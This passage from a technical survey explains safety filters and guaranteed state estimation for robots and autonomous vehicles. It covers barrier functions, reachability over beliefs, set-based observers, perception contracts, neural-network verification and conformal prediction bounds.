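Larger values of γ₁ and γ₂ don't always help. They make the controller react sharply to small changes in the estimate, which can lower the error it tolerates. They also make it more conservative. In one simulation, a robot had to follow a winding path in a corridor with walls 1 metre either side of the centre line. With both constants at 2 and an error of only 0.1, the robot stayed near the centre and did not follow the path.

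### A learned margin

Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, compare filters that test the estimate and subtract a margin with filters that look for one command that is safe across the whole state enclosure. Filters that subtract a margin tend to allow more collisions as errors grow. Filters that cover the whole enclosure can stall in front of an obstacle. If the obstacle may be slightly to the left or slightly to the right of the robot's path, steering left is correct for some of the possible states and wrong for others, so no single turn suits them all. (One of these filters, GUARDIAN, is designed for neural perception under attack.)

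Their first design takes the worst case over the enclosure for F + kB, the part of the inequality that doesn't involve the command, but evaluates the command's effect only at the estimate. Passing this test doesn't prove a command safe, because G may differ at the true state. Once the filter has chosen a command, it can calculate how much that difference could reduce the margin by which the inequality holds. If the margin is large enough to cover that reduction, the command satisfies the barrier condition at every state in the enclosure.

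Their second design replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network that outputs a margin. They first trained the network to copy the calculated margins, then trained it further on simulated runs, with penalties for unsafe states, departures from the proposed command and large margins. The network learned to shrink the margin where a run was safer than it needed to be.

This gained speed. On a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, the learned filter took 0.57 milliseconds per step against 2.27 for the calculated version and 45 for a filter that covers the whole enclosure. It also reached its goal slightly sooner. With their error setting at 0.3, an ordinary barrier filter broke a safety constraint in 17.7 per cent of 1,000 runs. The robust barrier functions of 2025 did so in 15.5 or 3.8 per cent, depending on their constants, and neither new filter did so at all. (No failures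 in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.3 per cent.)

The learned filter was also tested on a four-legged robot that underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18 per cent, and whose position estimate was deliberately shifted 15 centimetres sideways. The robot avoided both obstacles in all ten runs with the learned filter, but collided in three out of ten with the ordinary one. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if the two filters were equally good, all three collisions would still happen with the ordinary one about one time in ten.

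In exchange, the learned filter gives up the formal guarantee, as Rober and colleagues acknowledge. The network could give too small a margin in a situation unlike its training. Certifying its commands could address this, because the worst-case calculation works for any command, however it was chosen. The network could act as the untrusted proposer, and the checker could repeat the calculation before passing its command. The checker would need a method that provably finds the worst case, because the search that produced the training margins starts from several random points and could miss it.

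### Reachability over beliefs

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can supply a barrier function. It computes the safe set directly by treating control as a game in which the controller tries to keep the machine away from failure and an opponent chooses the worst disturbances within stated limits. The safe set contains every state from which the controller can prevent failure whatever the opponent does. The standard calculation assumes that the controller has access to the true state.

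Paudel and Borquez instead run the game on the machine's belief, which consists of the estimate and its covariance, the observer's own measure of the estimate's uncertainty. This answers both of their objections to filtering on the estimate alone. The true state may be closer to failure than the estimate, so they enlarge the failure region by κ standard deviations of position error, where κ is a number the designer chooses. The error also changes as measurements arrive, so they let the opponent choose each innovation, up to κ times its expected size. The calculation therefore accounts for the possibility that the next measurement will suddenly move the estimate towards the obstacle.

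If the position errors are Gaussian and the observer's covariance is correct, then in two dimensions a state that the method accepts is outside the failure region with probability at least 1 − e^(−κ²/2). This bound is 98.9 per cent for κ = 3 and 86.5 per cent for κ = 2.

Three simulations tested the method: an evader fleeing a pursuer, a quadrotor passing an obstacle in wind, and a car locating itself from a beacon whose signal got noisier with distance. The table gives the percentage of runs with κ = 3 that ended in a collision. The ranges for the pursuit cover three levels of initial uncertainty.

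| Filter | Pursuit | Quadrotor | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4–31.4 | 100 | 93.4 |
| Reachability on the estimate alone | 24.3–30.4 | 70.8 | 61.3 |
| The same with a large fixed margin | 4.1–7.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Barrier function over beliefs | 3.8–7.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Reachability over beliefs | 0.1–2.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the pursuit, filtering on the estimate alone was barely better than no filter because it intervened too late. A fixed margin helped a great deal, but corrections to the estimate could use it up even when the evader made no mistakes. For the quadrotor and the car, both the new method and a large enough fixed margin prevented every collision, but the new method interfered less. On the car, it acted in 29 per cent of time steps, compared with 49 per cent for the fixed margin.

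In the pursuit, the filter intervened in at least 91 per cent of runs, and the region it treated as unsafe was on average 14 to 37 times larger than the standard one, partly because the sensor noise was deliberately set high. The filter also uses a neural network to approximate the exact solution to the game. Where a more precise calculation was available for comparison, the network accepted as safe between 4 and 8.5 per cent of the region that the calculation marked as unsafe. The theorem covers the exact solution, so a checker could not rely on the network's output as proof of safety.

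### Safe at each instant and safe for the whole run

The 98.9 per cent applies to each instant separately, and Paudel and Borquez say they have not established the same probability for a whole run. If the risk of being in the failure region is 0.001 at each of 1,000 independent instants, the chance of at least one failure during the run is about 63 per cent. The Segway's filter ran 250 times a second, so it would complete 1,000 instants in four seconds.

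Real errors are not independent from one instant to the next. If a sensor has a fixed error throughout a run, either every instant is affected or none is, and the risk for the run stays near 0.001. If the failures fall at different instants from run to run, the risk can reach 100 per cent. Both cases are compatible with the guarantee at each instant.

In the pursuit results, 2.5 per cent of the five-second runs at the lowest initial uncertainty ended in a collision, although the theorem limits the risk at any instant to 1.1 per cent. This does not contradict the theorem, because the limit applies to each instant and risk can accumulate over a run, but the network's approximation errors may also have contributed.

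A designer can get a guarantee for the whole run by making the risk at each instant much smaller. The risk for the run is at most the sum of the risks at each instant, even if those risks are dependent. To keep the total below 0.001 over 1,000 instants, it is enough to keep the risk at each instant below one in a million. With Gaussian errors in two dimensions, this means raising κ from 3.7 to 5.3. That figure relies on the errors still being Gaussian more than five standard deviations out, which is hard to check because a calibration with a few thousand readings contains practically no errors of that size.

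Bounded-error theorems avoid this problem only if the error can never exceed the bound. If that is true of the cart's 3 metres, the proof holds for a run of any length. If 3 metres is only the 99.9th percentile of the calibration errors, each reading has a 0.001 risk of exceeding it, and the probability that the premise fails at least once in 1,000 independent readings is again 63 per cent.

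## Guaranteed bounds on the state when noise is bounded

Set-membership estimation computes the error bound that a bounded-error theorem needs. It assumes that every disturbance and sensor error stays within a known limit, and it computes the set of states consistent with those limits and all the readings so far, called the state enclosure. Fred Schweppe published the idea for linear systems in 1968, and Holzinger and Althoff (2026), in *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems*, count his work among the pioneering studies. They accept Kalman filters for non-critical uses but want guaranteed bounds for surgical robots and self-driving cars.

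### Predict, widen, intersect

At each time step, the software applies the model of the machine's motion to every state in the current enclosure and widens the result to allow for every permitted disturbance. It then works out which states could have produced the new reading, given the permitted sensor error, and keeps only the states in both sets.

Suppose a cart's position x, in metres, changes at each step according to

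next x = x + u + w

where u is the commanded movement and w is an unknown disturbance of at most 0.1 either way. A sensor measures x with an error of at most 0.5. The cart starts somewhere in [9, 11], and the command is u = 1.

The command moves the interval to [10, 12] and the disturbance widens it to [9.9, 12.1]. The sensor then reads 11.8, which is possible only if the cart is in [11.3, 12.3]. The two intervals overlap in [11.3, 12.1], which is narrower than either one.

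A second command of u = 1 gives a prediction of [12.2, 13.2]. If the sensor failed at this point, the enclosure would widen by 0.2 metres with every step but would still contain the cart. In general, an enclosure that contains the true state before a step also contains it afterwards, because the actual disturbance and sensor error are among those the software allowed for.

A reading can also bound the state on only one side. *Adaptive Threshold Selection for Set Membership State Estimation with Quantized Measurements* (Casini, Garulli and Vicino, 2023) gives an example in which an object moves one unit per step past the top of its sensor's range. The sensor can then report only "more than 1", and after k steps the enclosure is [1, k], which contains the true state but is nearly useless. Schiaparelli's software took its saturated sensor's maximum rate as the actual rate, so it produced a precise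 estimate that was wrong.

### When the sets do not overlap

Suppose the second reading is 14. The cart would have to be in [13.5, 14.5], but the prediction was [12.2, 13.2]. The intervals don't overlap, so at least one of the assumptions is false. *Distributed Set-Based Observers Using Diffusion Strategy* (Alanwar, Rath and colleagues, 2020) points out that engineers have long used this kind of check to detect faults.

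The empty intersection does not show which assumption is false. Either a sensor error of 0.8 metres or a disturbance of 0.4 would explain it, but a wrong starting interval alone would not. If the first reading's error was within the limit, the cart was then at 12.3 or less and could have reached at most 13.4 since, but a reading of 14 is possible only if the cart is at 13.5 or more.

A checker needs an explicit rule for an empty enclosure. It normally passes a command if the command is safe for every state in the enclosure, so when there are no states, every command passes. The checker should instead reject the command and start the backup, which must then work without an enclosure.

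Now suppose the true position is 12.3 and someone spoofs the sensor so that it reads 13.4. A genuine reading would have been between 11.8 and 12.8. The false reading implies a position in [12.9, 13.9], which overlaps the prediction in [12.9, 13.2], so nothing looks wrong. The enclosure is only 0.3 metres wide, so the cart's position seems better known than before, but the true position is 0.6 metres outside it.

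Genuine readings may not repair the damage. After another command of u = 1 with no disturbance, the cart is at 13.3 and the prediction is [13.8, 14.3]. A genuine reading below 13.3 would expose the contradiction, but a genuine reading of 13.5 leaves [13.8, 14.0] and excludes the cart again. (Some set-based estimators tolerate a limited number of attacked sensors, but they need other sensors to compare them with.)

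### The same readings in a Kalman filter

A Kalman filter describes the cart's position with a bell curve instead of an interval. If we treat each limit in the example as two standard deviations, the filter estimates 11.64 metres after the reading of 11.8 and predicts 12.64 after the next command. A reading of 14 is then four standard deviations from the expected value. The update formula still averages it in, giving an estimate of 13.26 with a standard deviation of 0.17. An engineer can add a test that rejects such readings but must choose its threshold, whereas in the set method the contradiction follows from the limits themselves.

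Both methods give wrong results with the spoofed reading of 13.4. The Kalman filter's estimate becomes 12.99, again with a standard deviation of 0.17, so the true position is about four standard deviations away.

The bell curve shows which positions are more likely, whereas an enclosure shows only which are possible. The Kalman filter also gains accuracy by averaging independent errors. The set method can't do this, because its assumptions allow the sensor to be wrong by 0.5 metres in the same direction every time. It is therefore more cautious, but it remains valid when the sensor has a constant offset within the limit, such as a slightly bent mounting might cause.

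### The shape of the enclosure

The enclosure is an interval for a single quantity, a polygon for position and speed together, and a polytope, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a polygon, for more quantities. Each reading can add faces to the enclosure, and Casini and colleagues note that the exact set soon becomes too complex to compute. The software therefore encloses the exact set in a simpler shape from a chosen family.

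The simplest shape is a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. Schweppe's successors also used ellipsoids. A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors called generators, and contains every point

c + ξ₁g₁ + ξ₂g₂ + … + ξᵣgᵣ

where each ξ lies between −1 and 1. Two generators make a parallelogram and three make a hexagon. Passing a zonotope through a linear model only requires multiplying its centre and generators by a matrix, and adding a disturbance only requires appending more generators to the list.

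The reading causes difficulty because it may cut off one corner of the set. A zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, so it cannot represent the shape that remains. A constrained zonotope can, because it adds linear equations that the ξ values must satisfy. With enough of these equations, it can represent any convex polytope. *Guaranteed methods based on constrained zonotopes for set-valued state estimation* (Rego, Raffo and colleagues, 2019) compares how the shapes behave under the three operations, with the following result for a linear model.

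| Shape | Move through the model | Add disturbances | Intersect with a reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | enlarged | exact | exact if each sensor reads a single quantity |
| Ellipsoid | exact | enlarged | enlarged |
| Zonotope | exact | exact | enlarged |
| Constrained zonotope | exact | exact | exact |

General polytopes are exact throughout, but according to Holzinger and Althoff, the computation needed to add disturbances can double with each extra state variable.

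Alanwar and colleagues compute the zonotope's intersection step with a formula that resembles a Kalman update. It moves the centre towards the reading by a fraction λ of the difference between them and adjusts the generators to match. For the cart's first reading, λ = 1 gives [11.3, 12.3] and λ = 0.5 gives [10.6, 12.2], while the exact intersection is [11.3, 12.1]. Every λ produces a valid enclosure, so a poor choice only makes it wider. An untrusted proposer could therefore choose λ, and the checker would only have to repeat the arithmetic.

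Shapes that bound the state more tightly take longer to compute. Casini and colleagues simulated two masses on springs, a system with four state variables, and a sensor that reported only which of 21 bands a position fell into. Parallelotopes, the simplest shape they tried, gave an average uncertainty of 0.66 either way. The most detailed zonotopes reduced this to 0.47 but took 90 times as long as parallelotopes, and the most detailed constrained zonotopes reduced it to 0.29 but took nearly 4,900 times as long. One step with parallelotopes took 0.16 milliseconds, so a step with those constrained zonotopes would take about 0.8 seconds, but a new reading arrived every 0.1 seconds.

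The difference was much smaller in a test by Rego and colleagues on a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables. Their constrained zonotopes were about a quarter smaller than ordinary ones and took 128 milliseconds per step, compared with 53 for the ordinary ones. A nonlinear model makes the prediction step slow for both shapes, which may explain part of the contrast. Both were too slow for the drone, which needed a new estimate every 10 milliseconds, although Rego and colleagues expect that better code and hardware would help.

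### How the excess accumulates

If an enclosure is slightly too large at one step, the excess carries into the next. For boxes, this is called the wrapping effect. In a plot of position against suitably scaled velocity, the state of a pendulum making small swings moves around a circle, and a square of possible states rotates with it. After an eighth of a full swing, the square has turned 45 degrees, and the smallest upright box that contains it is √2 times as wide. If the software draws a new box every eighth of a swing, the enclosure is 16 times as wide after one full swing, although the exact set of possible states is no larger than at the start.

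Zonotopes can rotate with the state, so they avoid this wrapping, but their lists of generators grow with every step and the software has to shorten them. It often keeps the longest generators and replaces the rest with a box that covers them, which brings back some of the wrapping. For nonlinear models, the software usually replaces the model with a linear approximation and widens the enclosure further, by the largest error the approximation could cause.

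This excess is safe because the enclosure still contains the true state, but the cart has to brake earlier, as it did with the crude Lipschitz margins. A larger prediction also overlaps with more false readings, so an empty intersection reveals fewer of them.

### Two estimates that keep the state between them

An interval observer avoids intersections by running two estimates, one that always stays above the true state and one that stays below it. For the cart, the upper one can follow the rule

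next upper = (1 − L) × upper + L × y + u + 0.1 + 0.5L

where y is the reading and L, the gain, sets how strongly the reading pulls on the estimate. The lower estimate follows the same rule with the last two terms subtracted. Comparing the upper rule with the cart's actual motion, where v is the sensor's error, gives

next (upper − x) = (1 − L)(upper − x) + (0.1 − w) + L(0.5 + v).

The last two terms can't be negative as long as w and v stay within their limits and L is positive. The upper estimate therefore stays above the true position if it starts there and 1 − L is not negative. Under this condition the error dynamics preserve order, so a higher estimate now leads to a higher estimate at the next step. With L = 1.5, an upper estimate that is 1 metre too high can be half a metre too low one step later.

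L also has to be above zero, because otherwise the readings have no effect and the interval keeps widening. For any L above 0 and up to 1, the width settles at 1 + 0.2/L metres, which is smallest at L = 1, where it is 1.2 metres. Intersecting sets gives predictions that are never wider than 1.2 metres once a reading has arrived, and the prediction in the example was 1 metre wide.

For several quantities, L becomes a matrix. If the matrix A describes the motion and C describes which quantities the sensors read, then A − LC must have no negative entries and must make errors die away. Some systems do not preserve order. For example, a vehicle's next gap to an obstacle is longest when its present gap is longest and its speed is lowest. The upper estimate of the gap must therefore use the lower estimate of the speed, so the upper and lower estimates must be computed together. *Guaranteed State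 Estimation via Indirect Polytopic Set Computation for Nonlinear Discrete-Time Systems* (Khajenejad, Shoaib and Yong, 2021) does this for nonlinear models with functions that take two states, rising with the first and falling with the second. Putting the upper limits first and the lower limits second gives an upper limit on the next state, and swapping them gives a lower limit.

Holzinger and Althoff know of no pure interval observer for general nonlinear discrete-time systems. The methods they review propagate upper and lower bounds on the state separately, but then intersect the result with the set of states consistent with the measurement.

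### A pendulum whose speed nobody measures

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Interval Estimation for Bounded Jacobian Nonlinear Systems by Zonotope Analysis*, argue that the condition on interval observers can be too restrictive to allow a good gain. In their test case, a simulated pendulum, the sensor reads the angle but not the speed. A gain can correct the estimates only through the error in the angle, so an error in the speed passes in full to the next step's speed. If A − LC has no negative entries, nothing can cancel that error, and it never dies away. With angle and speed as the state variables, no gain can therefore both keep negative entries out of A − LC and make the error die away. Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by changing coordinates, but the change makes the intervals wider.

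Xu and colleagues instead run one ordinary observer and compute a zonotope that contains its estimation error. The signs of the entries in A − LC no longer matter, and their chosen gain makes two of them −0.5 and −7.7. They also derive a simpler error bound from the observer's design. In the simulation, the zonotope gave tighter intervals, but the simpler bound narrowed faster at first for the unmeasured speed. Since the true state lies within both, they use the overlap. The combined intervals narrowed faster and ended up tighter than those of an interval observer published in 2021.

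The simulation allowed a disturbance of up to 0.006 in both angle and speed at each step and a sensor error of up to 0.001 in the angle. With 20 generators and the published gain, the enclosure should settle at about ±0.015 for the angle and ±0.13 for the speed. The latest reading alone determines the angle more tightly, to within 0.001, but the method does not intersect its enclosure with that reading. The speed interval is therefore the useful result. Most of its width comes from the disturbance, since an unexplained movement of 0.006 during a time step of 0.065 cannot be distinguished from a speed of 0.09.

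### Where the limits come from

Rego and colleagues write that the enclosure is "guaranteed by construction" to contain the true state. This guarantee depends on a correct model of the machine's motion, correct limits on the disturbances and sensor errors, and an initial set that contains the true state.

The initial set is usually the easiest to get right, because it can be wider than necessary. If the cart's initial set had been [0, 100] metres, the first reading would have narrowed the enclosure to [11.3, 12.3], only 0.2 metres wider than in the example. Limits on disturbances can come partly from physics, such as a motor's maximum force or a track's maximum slope.

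Limits on sensor error are harder to set. Engineers take them from the manufacturer's data sheet or use the largest error they saw in calibration, often with a margin added. Rego and colleagues set limits of 0.15 metres for their drone's satellite receiver and 0.51 metres for its barometer. Ordinary satellite receivers are often wrong by more than 0.15 metres, but this did not affect the test because the simulation drew every sensor error from within the limits. Casini and colleagues and Xu and colleagues generated their errors in the same way. These experiments measure how tight the bounds are and how fast the methods run, but they could not have shown the true state falling outside the bounds because a sensor error exceeded its limit.

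Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Set-based State Estimation for Unknown Dynamical Systems from Noisy Output Data*, calculate what a limit based on the largest observed error is worth. They draw N independent runs of sensor noise from a specified distribution and set the limit at the largest error in any of them. With confidence 1 − β, the probability that a new run exceeds the limit is then at most

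1 − β^(1/N).

For 1,000 runs and 99 per cent confidence, this is about 0.46 per cent. Reducing it to one in a million at the same confidence would take about 4.6 million runs. Because each sample is a whole run, the figure does not grow with the number of instants in the run, unlike the risks at each instant in reachability over beliefs. It never reaches zero, however, and it is only as accurate as the distribution the designer specified.

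The same arithmetic applies to real calibration runs if they are independent and resemble the machine's runs in service. A single error of 0.6 metres disproves a limit of 0.5 metres, and an empty intersection shows that at least one of the assumptions is false. Errors below 0.5 metres cannot prove the limit, however many there are, because the limit covers every situation the sensor will meet. A sensor could stay within the limit for a million calibration readings against brick walls and then exceed it at the first glass door.

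## Bounds on what a neural network reads from a camera image

A set-based estimator has to work out which states could have produced each reading. For a rangefinder this is easy, because the reading is a distance plus a small error. A camera delivers hundreds of thousands of pixel values, which depend on the machine's state but also on the light, the weather and everything else in view. No formula picks out the images that show a pedestrian or the edge of a runway. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) points out that even a lane is hard to define by the brightness of pixels. A neural network learns the connection between images and what they show from labelled examples, so there is no specification to prove it against.

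A checker can't easily avoid using such networks. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) prefer to guard AI components with simpler, conventional ones, but they concede that this is difficult for a self-driving car because the guard must also detect the other vehicles on the road.

Researchers have tried to get a bound in three ways: from the error the controller can tolerate, from the effect of small changes to the image, and from a record of past errors.

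### Working back from the controller

It is much easier to define what counts as leaving a lane than to define a lane itself. Hsieh and colleagues therefore start from the safety requirement and ask how large the network's error can be before the controller violates it. For example, a cart that needs 40 metres to stop and brakes when the estimated distance is 55 metres can still stop in time if the network underestimates the distance by any amount or overestimates it by up to 15 metres.

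The computer scientist Sayan Mitra and his colleagues call such a tolerance a perception contract. It assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates, which for the cart is every estimate up to the true gap plus 15 metres. The contract has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and every environment within a stated range, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the machine stays safe whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives.

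If correctness and conformance both hold, the real machine is safe, because the proof of correctness covered everything the network can output. Engineers can prove correctness with ordinary tools, since it involves only the controller and the machine's motion. Hsieh and colleagues did this for a simulated lane-keeping car. They searched for the smallest perception error that would make the car break its requirement, set the tolerance just below that, and used a program checker to confirm the result for the controller's C code. Conformance involves the network and the outside world, so they could only measure it, as the share of test images for which the estimate fell within the tolerance. They warn against reading this share as a probability of safety, because nobody knows how the test images relate to those the car will encounter.

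*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. A network finds known points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes from 2.3 kilometres out. The algorithm varies the daylight and the angle of the sun, fits a contract to 40,000 samples and computes every path the aircraft could take under that contract. If some paths leave the boxes, the algorithm splits the starting positions into smaller groups, drops some of the lighting conditions and tries again.

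After 12 rounds, the method had found a set of lighting conditions under which the contract was correct. All 30 random simulated landings within that set met the requirement, while eight out of ten outside it failed. The safe conditions were not obvious in advance. In nearly normal daylight, the system failed at some sun angles because glare hid the runway points, but it worked at the same angles in dimmer light.

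Conformance within the safe set was 92.4 per cent, so about one sample in 13 violated the contract. The safety theorem requires 100 per cent and therefore doesn't apply to the real network. The evidence that the aircraft lands safely is the 30 simulations, which are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent. In a second test, a drone flew through gates in fog and poor light. All 20 flights within the approved conditions succeeded and 19 out of 20 outside them failed, but conformance was only 72.4 per cent, again short of what the theorem requires.

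These contracts work well for finding the conditions in which perception fails. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reported that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the guarantees for drone landings on an aircraft carrier and that Boeing planned a trial on an experimental aircraft. A checker that relied on such a contract would also need to sense the current light or fog level.

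### Turning the contract round

At run time the machine has the estimate but not the true state, so it has to use the contract in reverse, going from the estimate to the states that could be true. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) proposed learning a map from each estimate to its likely error. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, compute a state enclosure, the set of all states that could have produced the estimate. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous state in the set were the true one.

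The correction was tested on simulated cruise control with two standard networks, one for finding vehicles and one for finding lanes. Three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather made 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe when the controllers received the true state. When they relied on the networks instead, only the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe, and the car crashed or left its lane in all 45 with fog or rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened journeys by only 2.8 per cent on average.

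In each of the other 12, according to the logs, the true state was at some point outside the computed set. Miao and colleagues had trained a second network on 5,000 examples to produce these sets, and on test data the sets contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. They expect any method that learns the sets from data to have the same weakness. Their theorem guarantees safety only if the set always contains the true state.

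### Every image within a small distance

Given an image, neural-network verification proves bounds on the network's output for every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most ε. Random testing can't establish these bounds, because even a tiny image has far too many such variations to try.

A network alternates weighted sums with a simple bend, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Take a toy network that sees two pixels, p and q, and outputs a distance in metres:

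10 + 5 × max(0, p − q) + 5 × max(0, q − p)

If both pixels lie between 0.4 and 0.6, each difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and each bent term between 0 and 0.2. Adding up the worst cases gives an output between 10 and 12. This range is valid but too wide, because p − q and q − p can't both be positive. The CROWN method accounts for such connections by enclosing each bend between straight lines. On this range, max(0, a) is at most 0.5a + 0.1. Replacing both terms with this upper line cancels p and q and gives an upper limit of 11, which is exact. In larger networks the limits are rarely exact, but the true output always lies between them.

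The result shows how much the output can change when the image changes slightly, but not whether the original output was correct. A network that outputs a 50-metre gap for every image would pass this test because its output never changes.

### GUARDIAN on the runway

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, combine a verified bound of this kind with a safety filter. They assume that an attacker may have altered each pixel by up to ε. At each step, the filter does the following:

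1. It takes the received image and considers every image within ε of it. The genuine image must be one of these.
2. CROWN bounds the network's output over all of them, which gives an interval for each state variable.
3. The filter widens each interval by e, the largest error the network makes on genuine images. The result is a state enclosure.
4. The filter passes the proposed command if it is safe for every state in the enclosure, whatever the permitted disturbances do. Otherwise it substitutes the command with the best worst case.

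For step 4, a reachability calculation done in advance gives each state a value V, which is zero or more inside the safe set. The filter tests whether

min V(next state) ≥ 0

where the minimum covers every state in the enclosure and every disturbance.

The test simulated an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s along a runway that extends 10 metres either side of the centre line. A network estimated the aircraft's position and heading from images of 8 by 16 pixels, and the filter could adjust only the steering. The attacker knew the whole network and could change each pixel by 0.021, which is about 5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image if brightness runs from 0 to 1. The attack steered the aircraft off the runway without the filter, but the aircraft stayed on from the same starting point when the filter was used. Each step took about 0.032 seconds to compute, well within the 0.1 seconds available.

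For about three metres of the journey, the enclosure extended past the runway's edge, so no command was safe for every state in it, and the filter ordered the sharpest possible right turn. The theorem covers this case because turning right near that edge helps from every possible position. If the aircraft was in a state from which some command could save it, the sharpest turn would do at least as well. The same reasoning would help the cart's checker, which could not certify even full braking when the estimated gap was below 45 metres. If the cart was in its safe set one step earlier and has not left it, full braking keeps it there, wherever in the enclosure it is.

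Rober and colleagues also simulated 100,000 paths consistent with the enclosures, and all of them stayed on the runway. The simulation moved any path that left an enclosure back into it, so it tests the filter on the assumption that the enclosures are correct.

The theorem assumes that the machine starts in its safe set and that the disturbances stay within their limits. It also assumes that, near the edge of the safe set, one direction of command helps from all the states in question. The enclosure must be small enough for this to apply whenever the filter intervenes. An enclosure that reached both sides of the runway would be too large, and the filter has to check for this at run time.

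The limits ε and e are harder to justify. An attacker who can rewrite the image data has no reason to stop at five brightness steps unless something else would detect a larger change. The error limit e has to hold for every genuine image, and verifying the network can't establish it. Rober and colleagues suggest measuring e in a calibration after training, which raises the problem of the rangefinder and the glass door again.

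In another test, a vehicle located itself from four beacons while an attacker slightly falsified the range measurements. With some beacon layouts, the position estimate was far more sensitive to the attack in certain places. The verified intervals widened there, so the filter was more conservative only where necessary. A fixed error bound would have made it equally conservative everywhere.

### Larger networks and more realistic changes

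The runway images had 128 pixels. The lane-finding network that Hsieh and colleagues used takes images of 512 by 256 pixels, over a thousand times as many, with three colour channels. Li and colleagues judged their landing and drone systems to be well beyond what verification tools could handle. CROWN's computing time grows only polynomially with network size, but the time needed for the reachability calculation grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

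Verification tools are improving, and developers compare them in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, which again compared speed and scalability on identical hardware. Faster tools still need a safety property to verify, and *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) notes that newer methods can handle larger networks, but that safety is still hard to define in terms of images.

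Pixel distance is also a poor measure of physical change. If a camera moves just enough to shift the image by one pixel, some pixels along a sharp black edge against a white wall go from 0 to 1. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) therefore bounds the images that geometric changes can produce. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) uses a three-dimensional computer model of a scene to bound every image a camera could see from a continuous range of positions. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera and perception module with a learned model, then bounds every path the whole system can take.

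*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) comes closest to what a checker needs, because it certifies the error against the true position. It requires a target of known shape, fully visible, with nothing else in the scene. A marker on a loading platform might meet those conditions, but a public road would not. In all four cases, the proof covers a model of the scene, and someone must show that the real scene matches it.

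### A bound from past errors

Conformal prediction treats the network as a black box. Engineers collect n images for which they know the true state and that they did not use for training, and record the network's error on each. They choose a permitted miss rate α and compute

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The bound q is the k-th smallest error. For a new image,

P(|x − x̂| ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

With 999 images and a miss rate of 1 per cent, k is 990, so q is the 990th smallest error.

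The method assumes that the n calibration errors and the new one are exchangeable, which means every ordering is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it lands among the lowest k with probability at least k/(n + 1). The errors need not follow a bell curve, and the network can be of any size. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025), by a group that includes Airbus researchers, uses the method to enlarge the boxes that two off-the-shelf networks draw around runways.

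A miss rate of one in a million needs at least 999,999 calibration images, because with fewer, k exceeds n. The coverage is also an average, so if 5 per cent of images come from dusk, a bound that always holds by day but only 80 per cent of the time at dusk still has 99 per cent coverage. Engineers can reduce this problem by calibrating separately for different situations. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lets the bound vary with the machine's state, because a network's accuracy may depend on the machine's position. In a test with a car that climbs a hill by building up momentum, this gave tighter safety guarantees than earlier methods. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Turnquist, 2025) extends the approach,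 which was again less conservative in two cases.

### When the estimate steers the machine

In a moving machine, each estimate affects the command, which affects where the camera takes the next image. An error that steers a car towards the kerb leads to more images of the kerb, so the images are no longer exchangeable with a calibration set from a car that kept to the middle of its lane.

One remedy is to calibrate on whole runs using the final controller. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) starts N runs from independent, randomly drawn states and counts the failures. By the same arithmetic as for sensor limits, if none of 1,000 runs fails, then with 99 per cent confidence a further run fails with probability at most 0.46 per cent.

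This guarantee covers only one controller. The certified-command design lets anyone act as proposer, and a new proposer may drive the machine into states that the old one avoided, where the network makes different errors. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) extends a guarantee from one version of a controller to the next by limiting how far the update can shift the distribution of runs. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights the old data to match the new controller, but these weights are hard to calculate when there are many variables. Other methods adapt to any shift by widening or narrowing the bound in response to observed errors, but according to *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers* they generally give no probabilistic guarantee for control.

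A change in the surroundings causes the same difficulty, whichever controller is used. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a way to measure whether an old guarantee still applies. They build a model that allows a range of probabilities for each possible estimation error, and verify the machine against the worst case within those ranges. They then collect data in the new environment and compute their confidence that its error rates fall within the ranges. In a synthetic navigation task, this confidence was between 65 and 78 per cent when nothing had changed. It fell to zero in ten altered environments, where the success rate had dropped from 100 per cent to between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent.

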